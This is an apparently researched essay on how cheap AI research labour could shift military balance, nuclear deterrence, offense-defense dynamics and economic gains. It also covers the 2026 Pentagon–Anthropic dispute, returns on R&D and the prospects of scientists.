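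*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of lead. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could win any conflict short of nuclear war, while one with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear even its rivals' nuclear weapons. Subnuclear dominance is much easier to imagine, because the leading country would not have to find every enemy submarine.

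### Who has the computing

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Stewart. If research labour is proportional to computing, the United States has about seven times as much as China. With a duplication exponent (λ) of 0.7, that amounts to about four times China's effective research effort.

Top AI researchers are spread more evenly between China and the United States than chips are. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. Researchers still decide much of what the models work on, so China's position is probably better than its share of chips suggests.

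The shares also measure where the chips are, not how they are used. Most American chips serve companies and their customers. If China put half of its computing into military research and the United States put in 5%, China would be using 5% of the world's computing for that purpose and the United States 3.6%. The American government could respond by buying more, but it would have to outbid those customers or order companies to give up capacity.

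American export controls on advanced chips help preserve the gap. Chinese companies have partly avoided them by renting chips in other countries, so the 10% understates what they can use. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

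Aschenbrenner expected China to compete anyway, by building power stations faster and stealing American algorithms. In the decade before he wrote, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. A shortage of chips has held China back more than he suggested, but stolen algorithms would let it do more with the chips it has.

### From designs to weapons

Suppose one side has ten times its rival's research labour. With λ at 0.7, its research effort is about five times as large (10^0.7), so in one year it produces as many new designs as its rival would in about five. Suppose both sides also need three years to turn a finished design into weapons that trained units can use. Three years is optimistic, since large American programmes take an average of 11 years from start to first use.

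After t years, the leader's designs are ahead by 4 × t years of ordinary progress. Its weapons in service are no better than the rival's for the first three years, and after that they are ahead by only 4 × (t − 3) years. The last column of the table shows what happens if the rival obtains each of the leader's designs after two years and then builds it.

| Years since the labour advantage began | Lead in designs | Lead in weapons in service | Lead in weapons if the rival copies designs |
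|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 years | None | None |
| 5 | 20 years | 8 years | 8 years |
| 8 | 32 years | 20 years | 10 years |
| 10 | 40 years | 28 years | 10 years |

The leader needs eight years to build a lead like the coalition's in the 1991 Gulf War. If the rival copies the leader's weapons with a two-year delay, the lead never grows that large. It never exceeds two years of the leader's progress, which equals ten years of progress at the ordinary rate.

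This example assumes that weapons research requires only thinking. If flight tests and other experiments limited the leader to twice its rival's pace, it would need 23 years to gain a 20-year lead in weapons. But Aschenbrenner expects robots to build factories and weapons quickly. If the production delay fell to one year, the leader in the example would reach a 20-year lead in year six instead of year eight.

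Cyber weapons need no factory, so a lead in research can become a lead in practice almost at once.

### Sabotage before the weapons arrive

The production delay is dangerous because it gives a rival that learns of the lead a reason to act before the new weapons arrive. After three years, the leader's designs are 12 years ahead, but its forces are no stronger.

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to act even earlier, while the AI is still in development. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would sabotage the project, and fear of sabotage would discourage anyone from trying to get there alone. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives the possible methods as cyberattacks on data centres and physical strikes on chips or power supplies.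 Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the right measures could make the standoff stable.

Large data centres are hard to hide, which makes the threat believable, but a rival would have difficulty knowing when to carry it out. Satellites can detect a missile test, but they can't show whether chips that answered customers' questions in the morning are being used to design weapons in the afternoon. Bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres could also start the war that the attacker hoped to avoid. Quiet sabotage through software seems more likely, though it would probably only cause delay. Delay would still help the rival, because in the example above the leader loses two and a half years' worth of designs for every six months of lost time.

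### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also gain military dominance simply by producing more of everything. Tom Davidson considers this route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If all countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. Davidson expects growth to speed up once AI and robots can produce more AI and robots, and he models a country's output as

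Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is its output at the start and k is a constant. In this model an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, so an early lead keeps widening.

Countries that trade freely grow as one large economy, so a country or group of allies would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson estimates that its share would reach about 70% if AI raised it as much as the industrial revolution raised Britain's.

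He considers copying the most serious obstacle. Rivals can buy a robot and take it apart, train their own models on the outputs of the leader's models, or send hackers and spies. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a concerted effort to prevent copying, most likely with the United States and its allies extending their controls on chips. That would mean giving up sales, but American policy partly favours exports. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes a plan for "global dominance through technology exports".

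A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of Davidson's essay argues that copying will become much harder once AI does the research, because no human employees will know the secrets and spies will have nobody to recruit. The commenter thinks a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then be enough. This may be true of algorithms that never leave a data centre, but weapons have to be used outside it, where an enemy can film them, capture them and examine the wreckage.

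*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, simulated thousands of contests between a follower and a leader with a head start of three months to two years. The gap closed in about 20% of runs, however long the head start. In 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the head start and on how fast investment could move, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's after 20 years. These percentages are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew the unknown quantities evenly from very wide ranges.

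In 96% of the hundredfold gaps, AI sped up its own improvement, but even these gaps took about ten years on average to develop. Sytsma also found that followers did best by responding while the gap was still small. Ten years is long enough for a worried government to enlarge its nuclear forces, which it could do without catching up in AI.

### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons have long allowed weaker countries to resist stronger ones. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, point out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. Yet the United States cannot dictate to Russia on matters over which Russia would risk nuclear war. This protection depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate.

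A country that leads in AI could try to remove a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons by destroying them all at once, disabling the networks that carry the order to fire, or shooting down the missiles. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do this, using better sensors to find submarines, tiny drones to sabotage launchers, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each missile.

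Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that a research lead would let a country find its rival's submarines, mainly for physical reasons. Radar hardly works through seawater, and sound travels through it in complicated ways. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another, and they can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. AI could combine faint signals from many kinds of sensor, but the country would have to place huge numbers of those sensors in the sea, some in waters that its rival patrols.

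The attacker also has to find every submarine at the same time. If a rival has ten at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding each, independently of the others, the chance of finding all ten is 60%. To have a 99% chance of finding all ten, the attacker needs a 99.9% chance of finding each. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing one could be catastrophic.

China and Russia also keep missiles on trucks, and AI should be good at spotting them in satellite images. But the defender can cover roads with netting, build decoy trucks or drive the real ones faster, and none of this requires advanced AI. A navy can likewise confuse listening equipment by playing recordings of a submarine.

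Missile defence against a nuclear attack has to be almost perfect. Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 missiles. At that rate, three of 300 nuclear warheads would get through. Intercontinental missiles are also much harder to stop, because they travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and can release decoys that cost far less than interceptors.

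Cyberattacks on command networks are harder to assess, since outsiders know little about the weaknesses or the defences. Some countries have prepared for losing their leaders. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed.

An attacker cannot rehearse an attack on the real targets, and the accuracy of a simulation is limited by what the attacker knows about closely guarded secrets. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons. A president would need to be nearly certain before attacking, so the defender only has to leave some doubt to deter an attack.

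Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, takes the opposite view, that a large enough lead could make a disarming first strike possible. Lalwani accepts that very fast progress could change her conclusion, because the defender might not have time to respond. There is a partial precedent in the American navy's tracking of Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, which was quite good but never good enough for a disarming strike. The Soviet submarines were noisier and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea.

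Nuclear deterrence will therefore probably survive a lead of a few years. It protects countries much less if they have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally, and a nuclear threat is hard to believe over a small dispute. There is therefore a realistic danger that the leading country could dominate others in conflicts below the nuclear level, even if it cannot gain a strategic monopoly.

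### When defenders get cheap labour too

Cheap research labour will not belong only to attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides increase their efforts together. In their model of cyber conflict, a system has N hidden flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and repairs D, each at random. The number that the attacker can still use is, on average,

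A × (N − D) / N

If an attacker and a defender each find 10 of 100 flaws, the attacker has 9 usable flaws. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker is back to 9, and if both find all 100, none is left. Equal growth in effort therefore helps the attacker first and the defender later. If only the attacker's effort grows, and the attacker finds all 100 flaws while the defender still finds 10, the attacker has 90 left to use.

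Garfinkel and Dafoe add that defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws. This will probably happen if attackers and defenders use copies of the same model, or similar models. Such models tend to approach problems in the same way, which makes AI research teams less productive but could make software safer.

However, in their model a flaw becomes harmless once the defender has found it. In an Epoch AI test that Stewart describes, the downloadable model GLM 5.3 studied fixes to the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users, and worked out how to attack unfixed copies. It succeeded against six recent versions, for about $1,000 each. Defenders will need to deliver fixes much faster to benefit fully from finding more flaws.

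In an invasion, when both armies are small, the attacker can concentrate on a gap in the defender's line. As both armies grow, the defender eventually has enough troops to cover the whole front. The outcome of a drone swarm attack depends on whether the defender can fill the air around the target with its own drones, and nobody knows yet whether it can.

Missile defence seems to be an exception. If an attacker fires A missiles, the defender fires D interceptors, and each interceptor has a chance P of hitting its target, the average number of missiles that get past is

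A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If a defender fires two interceptors at each missile and each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target, 4% of the missiles get through. That is four out of 100 or 40 out of 1,000, so growth on both sides keeps favouring the attacker. This helps nuclear deterrence, which depends on the retaliating country's missiles getting through.

### Smaller states and groups

A lead over China would not necessarily be a lead over everyone, because useful models spread to other countries. The price of a fixed level of AI performance falls about thirteenfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million with today's best model would cost about $6,000 in two years. The leading countries will have better models by then, but a small state could do serious damage without matching them.

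*AI and Cheap Weapons*, a forum essay, calls this "proliferation by default". It argues that AI makes the biggest difference to weapons whose main cost is expertise, including cyber weapons. Nuclear weapons remain expensive even with free expert advice, because they require enrichment plants and heavy industry. The essay probably underestimates how much practical skill other weapons demand. Export controls on chips are less useful against small groups than against China, because a small group can rent the little computing power it needs, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

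### Who controls the labour

Governments do not own the leading models, and in 2026 the US government and the American company Anthropic went to court over how the armed forces could use its Claude models. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). When talks failed, the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

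The Pentagon used two separate laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company challenged the designations in two courts, which reached different conclusions. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude but not to punish the company more widely (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering a further challenge.

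The judges in the majority thought the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered necessary. A human researcher who refuses a task usually withdraws only their own labour, but a change to a model affects every copy that receives the update. The Pentagon can reduce this risk by using several suppliers, as it already does. But by excluding Claude it loses some of the strongest research labour in the country, so America's 72% share of the chips is a poor measure of what its armed forces can use.

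The government has also sought influence over models before their public release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result amounts to a licensing system, although the order disclaims one. Thirty days could be enough to find and fix some weaknesses in government networks, but not nearly enough to design and build a new weapon.

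## Who gains economically, and how much

Research is only one use for AI labour, and it may not be the most valuable one. Copies of an AI model that propose drug targets can also process insurance claims or write a bank's software, and many more people earn a living from that kind of work than from research. Much of a discovery's value goes to people other than the discoverer, so a country can gain a great deal from research while the companies that do it gain little.

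### Research against ordinary work

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) disputes the view of Amodei and other heads of AI companies that AI will benefit the economy mainly through science. Its main evidence is American growth from 1988 to 2022, when output per hour of work rose by about 1.9% a year. About half of that came from giving workers more machines and buildings. Total factor productivity (TFP), the amount produced from the same labour and capital, grew by about 0.8% a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 percentage points of that to private R&D, and Epoch AI adds another 0.2 for public R&D. R&D would then explain half of TFP growth but only a fifth of the growth in output per hour. Better management, practice on the job and the spread of existing know-how explain much of the rest.

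The figure for public R&D comes from Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), who originally attributed a quarter of TFP growth to public R&D. In their latest version they attribute a fifth, which would lower the total for all R&D only from 0.4 points to 0.36.

Epoch AI also estimates that a 10% increase in labour across the whole economy raises output by about 6%, while a 10% increase in R&D raises it by a little over 1%, or by 3% on the generous assumption that R&D causes all growth in total factor productivity. Companies also capture only part of the benefit of their own R&D, so AI developers will probably earn more from automating office work than from automating R&D.

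However, the economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so the AI workers needed to add 1% to all labour could instead add 20% to research labour. By Epoch AI's figures, adding them to all labour would raise output by 0.6%, while adding them to research would raise it by about 2.2%. The advantage shrinks as research labour grows. Output would be highest with about one researcher for every five other workers, or one for every two on the generous assumption. This calculation ignores the delay before research raises output, and it assumes that the extra researchers have the equipment they need. Still, it suggests that Epoch AI is right that most AI labour should go outside research, but that research should get a much larger share than it does now.

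Epoch AI also predicted that AI would automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it could take over research, because researchers do much more than reason. It judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job, and for only one of the five most important. The prediction still looks right for laboratory science, but in mathematics AI was solving well-known open problems in 2026, before it could take over most ordinary jobs.

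### The return on a dollar of research

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimate how much society gets back from its R&D spending. (This is the same Benjamin Jones who modelled bottlenecks in research.) They imagine that the United States stops all R&D for a year and then carries on as before. It saves 2.7% of a year's GDP, but from then on it reaches every level of income a year late, which makes people about 1.8% poorer in each future year. The ratio of benefit to cost is

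(g / r) / (x / y)

where g is the growth that a year of R&D brings, r is the discount rate, which makes future income count for less than present income, and x/y is R&D as a share of GDP. With a discount rate of 5%, the ratio is (1.8% / 5%) / 2.7%, or 13.3. Each dollar of R&D therefore brings $13.30 in benefits.

The return falls to $4.90 if the benefits take 20 years to arrive. If new ideas are useful only once companies have built them into new equipment, the cost of the equipment counts too, and the return is $4.00 to $5.30. The return rises when the calculation includes what official statistics miss, including many product improvements and nearly all the value of longer lives. Jones and Summers settle on about $5 as a conservative estimate and think $10 or even $20 is plausible.

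The baseline calculation assumes that R&D accounts for all growth in income per person, an assumption Epoch AI disputes. If R&D adds only 0.4 percentage points of growth a year, the same formula still gives a return of about $3 per dollar spent. Research can therefore be an excellent investment even if it explains only a small part of growth, because countries spend so little on it.

These are average returns on existing research, and the return on a huge amount of extra research would be lower. With a duplication exponent of 0.7, a thousand times as many researchers would produce 126 times as much, so each would contribute about an eighth of what a researcher does now. The extra research would still be a bargain if an AI researcher cost a hundredth as much as a human one and the laboratories could keep up.

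Much of the benefit also goes abroad. In *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026) tracked productivity in 69 other countries after unexpected changes in American research budgets. An increase equal to 1% of the accumulated value of federal R&D raised foreign total factor productivity by about 1% after 12 years. The effect peaked at about 1.8% in countries outside the OECD, whose members are mostly rich, and at 0.7% in OECD countries. Poorer countries may gain more because they import more of their machinery or have less old equipment to replace. For non-military research, De Souza and colleagues estimate that the United States keeps at most half of the total benefit. A country that leads in AI research would probably also share much of the gain with other countries, unless it kept the results secret.

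### What a longer life is worth

The drugs that turned HIV from a fatal disease into a chronic one show how far sales can understate the value of research. Philipson and Jena (2005) write in *Who Benefits from New Medical Technologies?* that the 1.5 million Americans infected since the epidemic began gained at least five years of life each on average, or 7.5 million years in total. At $100,000 a year, which they call a low value, those years are worth $750 billion.

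American officials now use a much higher value. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the US health department's central estimate for a year of life as $611,000, with a range of $285,000 to $930,000. The estimate is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. At the central value, the 7.5 million years are worth about $4.6 trillion, with a range of $2.1 trillion to $7.0 trillion.

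Philipson and Jena estimate all past and future sales of the drugs at $74 billion, or roughly $120 billion in today's money. The years of life are therefore worth nearly 40 times what the companies sold the drugs for. The true ratio is probably somewhat lower, because this calculation counts years far in the future at full value, while the health department's method discounts them.

GDP includes the $120 billion and whatever the surviving patients earn and spend, but not the value of the extra years they live. When a retired person lives a year longer, the population is larger and output hardly changes, so GDP per head can fall. Jones and Summers cite the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the yearly gain from rising life expectancy has been worth more than the measured growth in consumption. Clean water and anti-smoking campaigns produced part of that gain, although they too relied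 on research.

At the health department's value for a year of life, even an expensive drug can be worth developing without helping many people. The capitalised cost of $1,778 million per approval equals the value of about 2,900 years of life, or perhaps 4,400 after adjusting for inflation. A drug that gave 5,000 patients one extra year each would cover that cost, before counting the cost of making and prescribing it. If AI does for medicine even a fraction of what Amodei expects, the gain could be enormous but barely visible in growth statistics.

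### Why growth forecasts differ so widely

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* forecasts that AI will add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual growth, probably near the lower end. In some economic models, growth reaches 20% or 30% a year once AI can do every task.

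A simple calculation explains most of this range. Suppose the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, AI makes some of it free, and the people and money no longer needed there move to the remaining work. If AI makes a share s of today's spending unnecessary, output can rise to 1/(1 − s) times its present level. The table spreads this rise over ten years.

| Share of spending that AI makes unnecessary | Total rise in output | Extra growth a year |
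|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 43% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 100% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 900% | 26% |

Forecasters who expect AI to take over a third of all work in a decade therefore predict growth near Inference Magazine's range, while those who expect it to take over nearly all work predict explosive growth. How fast AI takes over work matters as much as how much it takes over. If AI took 30 years instead of ten to take over the 30%, it would add only about 1.2% a year. Electricity took about 40 years to have its largest effect on productivity.

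The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones gave the best-known reason for caution in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They argue that growth depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve, however fast everything else advances. As automated goods get cheaper, their share of spending shrinks. Farming was once 90% of the economy and is now, after mechanisation, 0.8%, according to Inference Magazine. If AI does the same to legal advice and software, things such as nursing and housing may make up most of the economy, and growth will depend on how fast they improve.

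Acemoglu's estimate leaves out research because he did not expect AI to bring large scientific advances within ten years. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, think this omits the most important effect. They would call even a rise in long-run growth from 2% to 4% a year transformational, and over 35 years it would make incomes quadruple instead of double. The mathematical results of 2026 have exceeded what Acemoglu expected, though new theorems will take time to affect productivity, if they ever do.

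In Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025), investment in chips and better algorithms lets AI do more tasks, which raises output, and some of that output pays for more chips. Anyone can run the model with their own assumptions about how well AI work replaces human work, how hard it is to build chips quickly, and what happens to people whose tasks AI takes over. The last assumption can range from all of them moving to the remaining tasks to none of them working again. In the table's example, output would not rise at all if nobody could move, because the remaining tasks would gain no workers and would still limit total output.

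*GATE* also assumes that a single planner invests in everyone's best interest, which real companies and governments do not do. It includes research on AI itself but no other productivity growth, so it cannot be used to compare how much good AI does in laboratories and in offices. This omission probably makes its forecasts too low if AI does speed up science.

### Who keeps the gain

Innovators have usually kept very little of the value they create. Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Rivals copied the innovations and prices fell, so nearly all the benefit went to customers. Drug companies have stronger patents than most firms but do only slightly better. Philipson and Jena estimate that HIV drugs were worth $1.33 trillion beyond their price to patients, including people infected later, and earned producers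 $63 billion after manufacturing costs. The producers therefore kept about 5% of the total, and had to pay for their research out of that. *Surplus Appropriation from R&D and Technology Assessment Procedures* applies the method to studies of more than 200 drugs and also finds that producers keep a low share.

AI companies may keep even less of the value of what their models discover, because they mostly sell computing time and have no claim on the discovery. Some discoveries, such as theorems, can't be patented at all. When several companies offer equally good models, competition pushes the price towards the cost of running them. A company with an unmatched model could instead keep it private and use it to develop its own drugs, much as Isomorphic Labs does with its design software.

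AI companies spend most of what they earn on computing. Chip owners gain the most while chips are scarce, but that gain passes to the people who use the models once chips are plentiful.

Research budgets are also too small to support the AI industry. The world spends around $2 trillion a year on R&D, a round figure used by Coefficient Giving, and much of that goes on equipment, materials and trials. Li and Bye's figure of $1 trillion in annual revenue for the leading AI developers by the end of 2027, at fivefold growth a year, implies about $200 billion a year at the end of 2026. That equals a tenth of world R&D spending, though only part of the revenue comes from research. At current prices, even a fifth of the AI hardware expected by the end of 2027 would bring in more than the world's total R&D spending. The owners of those chips will need customers for work other than research, or will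 have to cut their prices.

The social value of research could be much larger than these revenues suggest. If AI made the world's R&D 10% more productive, the effect would be like spending another $200 billion on it. Jones and Summers conservatively estimate that each dollar spent on R&D produces $5 of social value, so the gain would be worth about $1 trillion for each year of research. Their estimate is for the United States, so the world figure is only a rough guide.

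How much a drug company keeps depends on its patents. A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, and trials use up many of those years, so a company that finishes a year sooner gets another year of protected sales. But AI also makes it easier for rivals to design a different molecule for the same target, as Nimbus did with zasocitinib. If every successful drug soon faces several such competitors, prices will fall earlier and patients or their insurers will keep more of the gain. Companies may then be less willing to pay for developing the first drug of each kind, which is usually the riskiest.

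As thinking gets cheaper, the things it must be combined with become more valuable. Inference Magazine gives the example of cotton weaving, where machines reduced the value of hand-weaving but raised that of printing designs on cloth. In drug development, this would apply to hospitals that can run trials, patients willing to enrol, well-kept medical records and factories that can make the drug. Takeda paid $4 billion for zasocitinib when promising molecules were hard to find. If AI made good molecules common, a seller would get far less for one, and hospitals with suitable patients could charge more.

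Patients and taxpayers should gain most in the long run, once patents expire and cheap copies arrive, as they did with earlier medicines. Until then, patients who cannot afford a drug gain nothing from it. Taxpayers pay for much of the basic research and often for the drugs too, so they have a good claim to any savings, but they will get those savings only if governments bargain over prices or pay for trials themselves.

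### What happens to scientists

In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) ask which questions an organisation should give to its most brilliant people, and how an unlimited supply of AI geniuses would change the answer. In their model, each question lies a distance d from existing knowledge. A routine worker applies that knowledge, so the value of the answer falls steadily with distance, as 1 − d/q, reaching zero at d = q. A genius works out the answer from scratch, which takes more effort the further the question is from existing knowledge. The genius's answer is worth 1 − ηd², where a smaller η means a more capable genius.

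The table shows an example in which q is 0.4, η is 1 for human geniuses and η is 2 for AI. The last two columns give the extra value of a human genius over the next best worker.

| Distance | Routine worker | Human genius | AI | Gain from a human genius before AI | Gain after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
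| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Before AI, a genius is most useful at a distance of 0.4, where routine workers can no longer help, because harder questions take too much effort. After AI arrives, human geniuses should move to the most distant questions, where their lead over AI is largest. AI also beats routine workers at every distance in the table. Managers may keep those workers in place for a while, out of habit or because of contracts, but in the long run they have no role in the model.

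The gain from a human genius falls at every distance, and its maximum drops from 0.84 to 0.25. Agrawal and colleagues do not model pay, but if pay followed this gain, even the best scientists would earn less. The model assumes that human geniuses stay at least as good as AI, which is already doubtful in parts of mathematics. If AI were better at every distance and in unlimited supply, the model would have no work for human geniuses either. On the other hand, the model treats AI labour as free, although the strongest AI systems can be expensive, and it leaves out experiments and people who work with AI.

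Cheap AI thinking makes medical scientists more valuable if their important tasks involve handling tissue or running instruments, at least until robots can do the same. Scientists who mainly analyse data or review the literature are in a weaker position. Many mathematicians earn their salaries partly by teaching, which protects their jobs for as long as universities want humans to do the teaching.

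The number of jobs also depends on what funders do with the savings. If AI does half the work of a project for almost nothing, a funder with a fixed budget can employ half as many people or support twice as many projects. When cash machines took over part of a teller's job, branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and, according to Inference Magazine, ended up employing more tellers. Electric street lighting, by contrast, left lamplighters with nothing to do. Laboratory science looks more like banking, because twice as many projects need people to run twice as many experiments, though funders would also have to pay for the extra equipment.
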